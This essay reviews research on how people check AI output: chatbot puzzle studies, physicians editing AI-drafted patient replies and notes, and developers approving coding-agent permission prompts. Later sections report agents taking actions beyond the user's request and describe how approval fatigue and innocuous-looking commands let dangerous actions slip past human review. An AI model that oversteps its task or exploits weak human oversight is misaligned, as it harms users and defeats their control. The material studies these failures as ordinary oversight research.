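Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for following a wrong answer, and distinguish it from cognitive offloading. Someone who offloads hands a particular task to a tool but keeps thinking about the problem, as when an accountant uses a calculator, while someone who surrenders stops thinking it through. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes surrender as AI output replacing the user's judgement instead of supporting it.

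That distinction concerns what goes on in a person's head, but Shaw and Nave had to infer it from the final answer. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrived at 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. The offloading label is also odd, because they apply it to people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and solved the puzzle correctly, and who therefore did little offloading. These were 19.7% of the pooled cases. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

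The accuracy figures allow a rough correction. In Study 1, faulty advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and people opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles where the advice was faulty. If the chat window made no difference to people who left it closed, the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in a net 27 or so of every 100 consultations, which is still a large effect. People followed the advice in about 80 of every 100, but in the other 53 or so they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

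People with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77.0% on average compared with 65.3% for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more faulty answers. In Study 3, where people rated each answer separately, they were about as confident with faulty advice as with correct advice. Still, each 10-point rise in confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right.

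### Time, money and feedback

Study 2 had 485 participants, some of whom had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On a puzzle without AI, accuracy was 46.9% with unlimited time and 32.6% with the timer. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the timer lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the AI was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. So when the AI was right, these people were more accurate with the timer than participants were with unlimited time and no AI.

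People followed wrong advice about as often with the timer (72.3% of the time) as without it (74.6%). In the pooled analysis, however, people under time pressure were less likely to reject a wrong answer and then find the right one. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which may explain part of this difference.

In Study 3, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

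| | Control | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong advice rejected after consulting the AI | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice followed after consulting the AI | 87.6% | 92.2% |

People rejected more than twice as much of the bad advice and also followed slightly more of the good advice, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of the chatbot. In terms of the rule, the money increased L and the feedback gave people a better idea of p. The experiment combined the two, so it can't show which one mattered more.

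Even with both, people followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they consulted. But 20 cents isn't much. If half the chatbot's answers are wrong and checking catches half of the errors, a check is worth 5 cents on average (50% × 50% × $0.20), plus the value of the lottery entry. At $12 an hour, 5 cents pays for 15 seconds of work. Some participants may have reasonably decided not to check.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. In Study 1, a one standard deviation increase in trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following it. The same increase in fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) was associated with about a quarter of the odds. Both patterns held in the pooled data, but fluid intelligence did not predict who followed the chatbot in Study 2.

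Both results fit the rule. People who trust the chatbot more expect it to make fewer errors, and people who are good at puzzles can check an answer faster and are more likely to find any error. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot and felt good about it.

### What workers say about their own checking

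Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The workers described 936 tasks they had done with it. For each task, they said whether they had done any critical thinking and explained their answer. They also rated whether six kinds of mental activity, from recalling facts to evaluating quality, took more or less effort with the AI.

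Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 tasks (59%). The odds of reporting it were about half as high with each additional point of confidence, on a five-point scale, in the AI's ability to do the task. The odds were about 30% higher with each additional point of confidence in their own ability, and about 36% higher with each additional point of confidence in evaluating the output. Overall trust in generative AI was not significantly associated with reported critical thinking once the model included these task-specific ratings.

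The reasons that people gave for not thinking critically, or for struggling to, cover every term in the rule:

| Term | Reason | Participants (of 319) |
|---|---|---|
| p, the chance of an error | They trusted and relied on the AI | 83 |
| d, the chance of finding it | They had trouble inspecting the output, for example because they didn't know the subject | 58 |
| L, the loss if it passes | The task seemed trivial | 55 |
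| c, the cost of checking | They lacked time | 44 |

One sales representative had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, and so didn't "have much room to ponder over the result". Another 11 participants said that critical thinking wasn't part of their job, in one case because colleagues would verify the text. These explanations fit the rule well, but people gave them afterwards, so they don't show that anyone weighed the pros and cons of checking at the time.

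Participants also described a shift from producing work to overseeing it. They spent less effort finding information and more verifying it, and less effort solving problems and more fitting the AI's answer to their needs. They reported that recalling facts took less effort in 72% of cases and more in 4%, while evaluation took less effort in 55% and more in 16%. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to look for relevant laws said it made things up to support his argument, and that checking took valuable time.

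The survey is correlational, and Lee and colleagues say it doesn't establish causation. Confidence in the AI may lead people to check less. But people who don't check find fewer errors, which could keep their confidence high, and some may be confident because the AI is good at that task. The survey didn't measure whether the outputs were right.

The study by Lee and colleagues also relies on people's reports about their own thinking, which are unreliable. The researchers noticed that participants sometimes confused less effort in general with less effort spent on critical thinking. Forty-five participants described changing the style or tone of the output as critical thinking, although such a change can leave a faulty argument intact. So 59% is probably too high an estimate of how often people tested the reasoning.

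### When deferring is the sensible choice

It seems odd to criticise people for going along with an AI that is better at the task than they are. Shaw and Nave agree that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", and write that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal in areas such as risk assessment.

Being worse than the AI isn't enough to make a check pointless, however. Suppose that an AI makes errors in 4% of reports and a reviewer working alone would make errors in 10%. If she catches and fixes 60% of the AI's errors, only 1.6% of the reports remain faulty. What could make her checking harmful is the number of sound reports she spoils. If she fixes every error she catches, ruins every sound report she flags, and both kinds of mistake cost the same, her review improves the work only when

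p × D > (1 − p) × F

where D is her detection rate and F is her false alarm rate. With p at 4% and D at 60%, F has to be below 2.5%.

Many reviewers would fail that test on material they don't understand. In the experiment with entrance exam questions, people who read the full reasoning trace caught 46% of wrong answers but also rejected 25% of right ones. At those rates, they would do better to accept every answer if the AI was wrong less than about 35% of the time. The experimenters made it wrong half the time, so checking looked more useful than it would with a reliable AI.

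Shaw and Nave's own results also favour using the chatbot. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers from the chatbot, accuracy in Study 1 averaged about 51% with access to it and 46% without. Access would have improved accuracy as long as the chatbot was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles, assuming people used it in the same way.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, try to avoid the objection by using questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer, and in the first experiment they did so 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it.

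Without money at stake, people with AI access got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. So at least some people with access must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Only the third experiment measured confidence, which averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

In later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. In the fourth experiment, where they were reminded of this before every question, people with AI access declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2% without the payments. They also consulted the AI less often and got 16% right instead of 11%. People without AI declined 41% of the time under the same payments, so the payments only slightly narrowed the gap in how often the two groups declined.

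Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. When a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, answering pays on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the third experiment, people with AI and money at stake had an average confidence of 73.5, so by their own estimates, answering usually made sense. Their mistake was trusting the advice so much. Even that may have been reasonable given their experience with other chatbots, since three stronger models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried were frequently right on all but the hardest question.

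The case for deferring therefore depends on whether people know how reliable the AI is on the task in front of them, and often they don't. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes users who may know an AI's overall record but can't see where its gaps are. It sets the value of using the AI on task x at

U(x) = 1 − σ²(x) / q

where σ²(x) is the expected squared error on that task and q is higher when the stakes are low or checking is easy. Not using the AI has a value of 0. Suppose that q is 1 and that σ² is 0.1 on nine tasks and 2 on a tenth. Using the AI is worth 0.71 on average, so a user who knows only the average will use it for everything. On the tenth task, it is worth −1.

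Experiments with trick questions can't show how often people at work are in that position. Shaw and Nave's puzzles tempt people into a particular mistake, and the chatbot made that mistake half the time. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presented the findings as having significant implications for anyone who manages people. That may be right, but while the experiments show that people miss many errors when the AI is wrong, whether they should have checked depends on how often it is wrong. If half of all reports contained a $500 error, a $5 check that finds 60% of them would be worth $150, and skipping it would be foolish. If one report in 200 did, the check would be worth $1.50, and skipping it would make sense, at least for a worker who bears the loss herself.

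People might also catch a different share of errors when errors are rare. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is untested whether people would give up answering "I don't know" as often if the AI were usually correct. Older research on monitoring suggests that people get worse at noticing faults when they rarely see them, so people at work could catch an even smaller share of errors than people did in these experiments. Or they could catch a larger share, since a purchasing manager knows her suppliers and can open the quotes. She would have to check some of her assistant's supplier comparisons to find out how often they are wrong.

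## What light edits change and what they miss

A company could find out whether purchasing managers check their memos by comparing the AI's drafts with the versions they send. Medical researchers have been able to do this because some hospital systems keep both. Doctors mainly use AI to draft clinical notes and replies to patients' questions. The questions arrive through a patient portal, the secure website of a clinic or hospital. A clinical note is the record of a visit, which an "ambient" AI tool drafts from a recording of the conversation. In both cases, a clinician is supposed to read the draft, make any needed changes, and send or sign it.

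### Four faulty replies out of eighteen

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors edit AI-drafted replies to patients. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a draft to edit and "send" to a fictitious patient. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One had a typo in a medication's name, one gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug.

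Diabetic ketoacidosis is an emergency in which the body has so little insulin that it breaks down fat for fuel, and acids build up in the blood. A child with it may vomit and have stomach pain, as with a virus, but may also be very thirsty, urinate a lot and breathe fast. The draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses. To catch the error, a physician had to know what the signs meant together and work out from the message what might be wrong before accepting the draft's answer. As with the bracket memo, rereading the draft wouldn't have helped much. Five of the 20 physicians flagged the error, though the other 15 presumably knew about ketoacidosis too.

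Physicians did little better on the typo than on the other errors, although it seems like something proofreading could catch, at least for someone who knows the drug. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and the average miss rate was two thirds. Only one physician fixed all four.

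Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 13 missed the error in each draft, so at least four must have edited it without correcting the error. Across all four drafts, physicians who had edited the text accounted for between a third and a half of the misses.

But editing was associated with better results than sending a faulty draft unchanged, which left the error in. By the same calculation, physicians who edited a faulty draft fixed the error between 50% and 60% of the time.

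Afterwards, 75% of the physicians said the drafts were safe to use, 90% said they trusted them and 95% found them helpful. Only one physician had not just sent a patient a message containing an error, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had done so. Biro and colleagues suggest that vigilance may have dropped because most drafts were fine. That explanation is plausible in a busy clinic, but less so in an experiment with only 18 messages, where more than one draft in five was faulty.

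### Most early drafts went unused

The physicians in the simulation always had a draft to review. At work, clinicians can ignore the draft and write their own reply, and in the first pilots they mostly did so. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In the best known, a 2023 pilot at Stanford, GPT-4 drafted 9,621 replies for 162 clinicians, who used an average of 20% of them. Clinicians in two other pilots used 12% and 17.5%. In the pilot with the 17.5% rate, they used only 2.6% of drafts with minimal edits or none.

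A randomised trial of physicians' replies to patients, also in the review, found that those with access to AI drafts spent more time reading, spent no less time replying, and sent longer replies. In the trial's examples, physicians kept the draft's pleasantries but made substantive edits rather than light ones.

These results suggest that doctors don't automatically approve AI drafts, but a doctor who ignores a draft hasn't necessarily checked it. The Stanford clinicians complained about tone and relevance as well as accuracy, and a doctor can discard a reply after one line because it sounds wrong. We also can't learn much from the averages about the drafts that clinicians did use. The Stanford pilot found no change in the time spent reading or writing, but if clinicians used one draft in five and halved their writing time on those, the average would fall by only 10%. Researchers at New York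 University did find a saving of about 20 seconds, or 7%, per response, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, though they warned that reviewing and editing the drafts might offset it.

Together, the two kinds of evidence give a rough estimate of how many faulty drafts reach a patient with the fault intact. If clinicians use 20% of drafts, choose faulty ones as often as sound ones, and miss two thirds of the faults, as in the simulation, the figure is about 13%. It would be lower if clinicians tend to throw out the bad drafts, and higher if they use more drafts. In the pilot that started at 17.5%, use rose to 35.8% at a follow-up that included nurses, which would raise the estimate to 24%.

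### How far a draft is from the doctor's own reply

Another approach is to ask how much a clinician would have to change. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, started from 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a large academic hospital and built a measure that compares an AI draft with a reply by a clinician. A language model goes through the clinician's reply sentence by sentence and looks for matching content in the draft. Whatever the draft lacks counts as an expected addition, and whatever is left over in the draft counts as an expected deletion. Then

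precision = matches ÷ (matches + deletions)

recall = matches ÷ (matches + additions)

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the draft has eight sentences, the doctor's reply has four, and one matches, precision is 1/8, recall is 1/4, and edit-F1 is 0.17. A score of 1 would mean the doctor had nothing to change.

Three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers averaged 0.10 without adaptation when their draft replies were scored against replies by paid experts. The best adaptations raised this only to 0.14. On a second set of partly synthetic messages, the averages were 0.16 without adaptation and 0.20 at best. The drafts did much better on a looser score for themes such as empathy, medical assessment or logistics, averaging 0.58 on the first set. So they tended to contain the right kinds of sentence but few of the details the clinician would have included.

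The drafts were especially weak at asking patients for more information. A doctor replying to someone with back pain might ask whether the pain has only been in the lower back. A draft without that question still reads as complete, even though the answer could change what the doctor recommends.

Dartmouth's announcement of the research, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), says that physicians may spend more time editing AI responses than it would take to write them. That may be true, but Seegmiller and colleagues estimated the editing load by comparing pairs of texts and didn't time anyone editing. Their measure also assumes that a clinician edits until the draft has the content she would have written herself. She might reasonably stop earlier, since two good doctors can answer the same message differently. (Seegmiller and colleagues had three experts answer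 the same 40 messages to see how much they differ.) Or she might stop too early, as most of the physicians in the simulation did. A low score means that the doctor's own reply would have been very different, but it doesn't show whether she would have taken the time to write it.

### What editing time leaves out

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared the time clinicians spent editing AI-drafted and ordinary clinical notes in 14 emergency departments of Inova Health System in Virginia. Clinicians chose when to use the AI tool, so researchers could compare each person's AI-drafted notes with the same person's ordinary ones. Among 164 clinicians, the median editing time was 19.2 minutes for AI notes and 18.4 minutes for ordinary notes. The median difference within clinicians was 0.17 minutes, or about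 ten seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from one minute less to about one and a half minutes more (p = .349).

We cannot conclude from this measure that clinicians review AI notes as carefully as their own, or that the tool saves no time.

Editing time counts only the work done after a first draft exists. It therefore includes reviewing and revising an AI's draft, but leaves out the time a clinician spends typing or dictating the first draft of an ordinary note. Suppose a doctor dictates a note in eight minutes and revises it in 18, and also spends 18 minutes on an AI draft. Editing time is the same for both, but the ordinary note took her 26 minutes in all. The clinicians at Inova typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note, which fits with a saving in drafting time.

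Equal editing time doesn't mean equal scrutiny. A doctor who has just dictated a note knows what she put in it, so she can spend her revision adding a test result or tidying up. With an AI draft, she has to do the same work and also check whether the text is right. If each revision takes 18 minutes, she may have checked the AI draft efficiently or hardly checked it at all.

The measurement also misses some checking. Timing starts only when a doctor first types or places the cursor, so it leaves out any reading she does before then. It also leaves out periods of more than a minute without keyboard or mouse activity, when she may be thinking about the diagnosis.

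Kashiouris and colleagues did not assess whether the notes were accurate, but they found that 18.3% of ordinary notes contained text copied forward from earlier records, compared with 9.4% of AI-assisted notes. Doctors were already signing text they hadn't newly written before the AI tool arrived, so ordinary notes aren't a perfect standard of careful work.

### Changes of form and changes of substance

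The other common measure is edit distance, which counts the words someone inserted, deleted or replaced between the draft and the final text. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study, reports it as a percentage for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the AI's words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. The average edit distance for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

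A 9% change could be trivial or could reverse the diagnosis. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looked at the edits themselves in 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. The examples below come from the paper. The last column is added here to show which are light edits and which change the claims.

| AI draft | Final note | What changed |
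|---|---|---|
| "right arm" | "R arm" | Form |
| No greeting | A sentence saying it was a pleasure to see the patient | Form |
| "Keppra one pump BID" | "Keppra 500 mg BID" | Substance: the dose of an epilepsy drug, taken twice a day |
| "Cramping" | "Cramping at night" | Substance: when the symptom occurs |
| "due to" | "likely due to" | Substance: how sure the doctor is of the cause |

By edit distance, the greeting is the largest change in the table, and the word "likely" is among the smallest.

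Guo and colleagues sorted 713 edited passages into categories, with some passages in more than one. Clinicians changed details about tests or procedures in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. They swapped lay and technical terms in 7.2%, changed abbreviations in 4.5% and adjusted politeness or rapport in 3.1%. They changed how certain a statement was in 4.1%, which Guo and colleagues count as an edit to language and style, although adding a word like "likely" also changes the claim.

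That is far more substance than the habit of light editing would predict, and a corrected dose is hard to dismiss as a matter of style. But the sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how often they left a faulty draft alone. The categories also describe what a passage is about, and none covers reorganising or shortening the text, although clinicians often did both. Deleting a duplicate sentence about a drug would probably count as a medication edit. Guo and colleagues also had no recordings of the visits and did not verify the facts, so they can't rule out that some edits introduced errors.

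Part of the reason doctors edited these notes so much more thoroughly than physicians in the simulation edited their messages must be that they had been in the room. A doctor who has just heard a patient describe cramps at night can see at once that the note leaves out the timing. She already knows what the patient said, so checking the note takes little effort and is likely to work. The physician with the message about the sick child had to come up with the diagnosis herself, with a ready-made alternative in front of her.

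Some edits to the notes do show that kind of reasoning. In one case, the draft gave a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the skin and muscles, and the clinician changed it to a suspected drug reaction after a negative blood panel. To make that change, the clinician had to consider whether the diagnosis followed from the test result.

### Why clinicians make the changes

It's hard to tell from the text alone why a clinician made an edit, so Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians who used one of these tools. Seventeen talked about protecting the accuracy of the record. Twenty-five wanted more precision or completeness for their specialty, 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary needs, and 26 wanted a professional note that was easier to review. The interviewers had shown them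 sample edits of these kinds, which probably prompted some of the answers. The study also counted clinicians rather than edits, so its figures may not match the share of edits made for each reason.

Some of the reported errors were serious. One AI draft attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Another included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy orders, because a nurse had come into the room to talk about them. Clinicians also added "pertinent negatives", symptoms the patient said were absent, when the draft had left them out. They could spot these omissions because they remembered asking the questions.

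Other edits change the draft's meaning for reasons that have little to do with checking it. One clinician said that clinicians have to write that a patient's neuropathy (nerve damage) is "likely due to" diabetes, not "due to" it, because there are always other possibilities. Another had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection. These may be good rules, and they make a note more honest when the evidence is uncertain. But a doctor can routinely apply them to every causal claim on the page without asking whether diabetes explains this patient's nerve damage.

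### What an edit can prove

An edit is evidence of checking only to the extent that people who check make more edits than people who don't. Suppose that half of all reviewers check their drafts and 5% of drafts are faulty. Everyone, whether they check or not, adjusts the tone of 60% of drafts. Those who check also correct 80% of the faults. They then edit

60% + (40% × 5% × 80%) = 61.6%

of their drafts, and the others edit 60%. A supervisor who sees that a draft has edits should raise her estimate that someone checked it from 50% to 50.7%. If she sees no edits, she should lower it to 49%.

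The result depends on how often reviewers who don't check are assumed to edit the tone anyway. If they edit only 30% of drafts, an edit raises the estimate to 67%. But the rate could be higher, because someone who wants to look diligent can easily change a few words. Others may sincerely believe that they are checking, like the knowledge workers who told Lee, Sarkar and colleagues that adjusting the tone was critical thinking.

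Someone may also have read a text carefully and left it unedited. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues that they say findings aloud during the visit, such as which arm has the rash, so that the tool will record them, and that they sum up the plan before the patient leaves. A doctor who does this well will often get a draft that needs few changes, and could read it closely and sign it as it stands. It would therefore be unfair to judge the diligence of physicians in the pilot study by the share of words they changed, which ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The median share also varied by specialty, from 8.3% in family practice to 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine).

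Lee and Yu's chatbot asked each student to choose between accepting and adapting a suggestion and to explain why. On a scale for how critically people evaluate AI responses, the students who adapted averaged 1.61 and those who accepted averaged 1.44 (p = .649). With only 44 students, the study can't rule out a real difference. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.6 points in favour of accepting to 0.9 in favour of adapting. The students who accepted were more satisfied (4.63 compared with 4.14, p = .036). So the choice to adapt may depend more on whether students liked a suggestion than on how hard they thought about it.

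The written reasons are more informative. One student who adapted the suggestions had judged their relevance and accuracy against the prompt and the course content. Another student said that the recommendations could improve a presentation, but that only test trials would show whether they did. Some students who accepted the suggestions also gave reasons, for example that the suggestions had helped them see areas for improvement. But the chatbot required an explanation, which may have made these students think more than they otherwise would have.

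An edit that repairs a fault is much better evidence. If the purchasing manager adds $6,200 for freight to Northfield's total, the finance director can be fairly sure that she read the quote to the bottom. He still can't infer that she would have caught a different mistake, such as a wrong quantity. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, the 19 physicians who did not get a perfect score fixed about 23 errors between them, but each also sent at least one error to a patient.

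## How approval becomes a habit when requests repeat

The physicians in that simulation had 18 drafts to review and could rewrite any of them. A developer using a coding agent may face that many decisions in a few minutes, most of them yes or no.

A coding agent is an AI system that builds software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Many agents use permission prompts, which ask the user to allow one action before the agent carries it out. According to the *permission modes* page of Anthropic's documentation, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode in which it stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. The user can allow or refuse the action, and for some commands can click "don't ask again".

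Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the drawback of repeated requests "approval fatigue", meaning that people gradually stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

### Commands and plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

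No high approval rate, including the 97%, can establish that on its own. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, users who refuse 3% of commands are refusing about thirty times as many as they need to. Most refusals would then have to be for reasons other than danger, such as wanting the agent to try a different approach.

The comparison with plans is more informative, because it shows that people who use the same product will say no when they have a reason to. But rejecting a plan may not mean the same thing as rejecting a command. A user who likes most of a plan may have to reject it to get one change, even if it contained no error. Plans are also much rarer than commands, so users might reject more commands than plans overall. At the average rates, a session with one plan and 50 requests to run commands would have 0.39 rejected plans and 1.5 rejected commands.

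Still, there is good reason to expect people to read a plan more closely than a command. A plan shows what the agent intends to do, and the user can compare it with the task they have just described. Commands arrive while the user is thinking about something else, and each shows one small piece of the work, often in notation that takes effort to decode. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent designs, finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the prompts most common in real products show a raw command on a single line. Some products, such as Devin, ask users to approve the plan instead of each step.

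Commands and plans also differ in their stakes and in the time involved, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that one command in 10,000 would do $1,000 of damage and that reading catches half of these. Reading a command is then worth five cents, or three seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour. Now suppose that 39% of plans need a change, that a bad plan wastes half an hour, and that reading catches 80% of the bad ones. Reading a plan is then worth about $9.40, or more than nine minutes. With numbers like these, a person could sensibly skim the commands and study the plan, although a developer with access to a company's production database could lose far more than $1,000 to a bad command.

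A plan can also reveal a missing step, which permission prompts would not show because they appear only for steps the agent tries to take. If the purchasing manager had asked an agent to compare her suppliers, it might have requested permission to open Northfield's quote, open Harlow's and save a table. She would have been right to allow each request, and the memo would still have left out freight.

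### What people look at in a prompt

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. They could select more than one answer:

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They check which file the request names | 31.8% |
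| They focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

Salerno and colleagues point out that the share of people who have become less careful is probably an underestimate, because it is self-reported. One interviewee said that approving requests defeats the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another found it exhausting to read each request and approve it by hand.

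Most of the survey's respondents say they pick out the requests that seem riskiest and focus on those. This is a sensible way to handle hundreds of prompts, and it explains how someone can approve nearly everything and still refuse a request to delete a folder.

However, this kind of sorting works only when the danger is visible in the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", an ordinary-looking command that runs whatever the script contains. A user who looks for words like "delete" will approve it, and so will one who carefully reads the whole line. To know what the command does, the user would have to open the script, so even a careful reading of the prompt is another case of surface review.

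The same paper examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few fall into both groups). The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. That seems plausible, but incident reports leave out the sessions where careless approval did no harm, so they can't show how risky the habit is.

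By June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had also created a rule that allows certain shell commands without asking, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules are very broad, such as those that allow anything run through Python. 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. So the 97% covers only the prompts that people still receive. Users have presumably exempted many of the commands they consider routine, and they still approve nearly all of the remaining prompts.

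### One dangerous prompt

To measure how often people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

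Only 143 of about 1,050 testers (13.6%, plus or minus about two percentage points) caught the dangerous command. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to support its upcoming switch from manual approval to an automated check as the default, and poor human performance strengthened its case. The numbers may still be right, but the company chose the commands, the setting and the figures to report. It gives no example of a swapped command, so readers can't check whether the commands were "clearly dangerous".

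The setting probably encouraged approval, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Testers might not care what happens to a practice folder, even if they would never delete a customer database. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try to look competent, which should have made these testers more careful.

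The drop from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. It may show that testers paid less attention as prompts repeated, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the timing of the swap. If it didn't, the testers who saw the dangerous command late could have been less careful from the start. Someone who approves everything in half a second gets through more prompts than someone who reads them, and is more likely to have seen 50 before the swap.

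Suppose careful testers catch 20% of dangerous commands and fast clickers catch 5%, and neither group changes during the session. If the early swaps reach four careful testers for every fast clicker, the catch rate for early swaps is 17%. If only fast clickers see 50 prompts before the swap, the rate for late swaps is 5%. That would reproduce the published result without anyone becoming less careful. Randomizing when the swap happens wouldn't fully settle whether testers became less careful, since fast clickers would still have seen more prompts by any given minute. The researchers would have to assign the number of prompts each tester sees before the swap.

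Anthropic also doesn't report how many testers were in the early and late groups. If the late group had 60 people, the 5% would be just three of them.

The study's results also lack a false alarm rate. If testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, as Claude Code users do in general, a 17% detection rate would give a d′ of about 0.93, and a 5% rate would give a d′ of about 0.24. At 0.24, testers would hardly be distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones. If they never refused a harmless prompt, even the 5% rate would reflect some real attention. Still, the overall detection rate of 13.6% is very low for a danger meant to be obvious, and is unlikely to come from people who carefully read every prompt.

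### People who said no more often

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) got a very different result when studying people outside the software industry. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging an airport trip. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action.

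Participants blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped the task and allowed 94.1% of those the task required. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished the two, was about 1.8, and they approved only 73% of actions overall. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Of 34 participants, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling, and about a third allowed each of the other overstepping actions, including reading private messages.

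These people may have been more alert because unwanted actions were common, but other factors could also explain it. They saw far fewer prompts than many coding sessions involve, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Before the task, they had also answered questions about whether an assistant should spend money, send things, delete things or read private information, which may well have put them on guard.

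For a second group of 44 people in the same experiment, a model approved eight of the actions automatically, so they saw only ten prompts, seven of which overstepped the task. They approved those seven 46.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the first group. They were no stricter despite seeing fewer prompts and a higher share of bad ones, though perhaps they trusted the model to have filtered out anything serious.

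### Why people miss rare errors

The best evidence that rarity itself causes misses comes from laboratory studies of visual search, where people look for an object among others. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looked for tools in displays that resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

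Experts also miss more cases when cases are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, an article on research by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, reports that mammographers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common.

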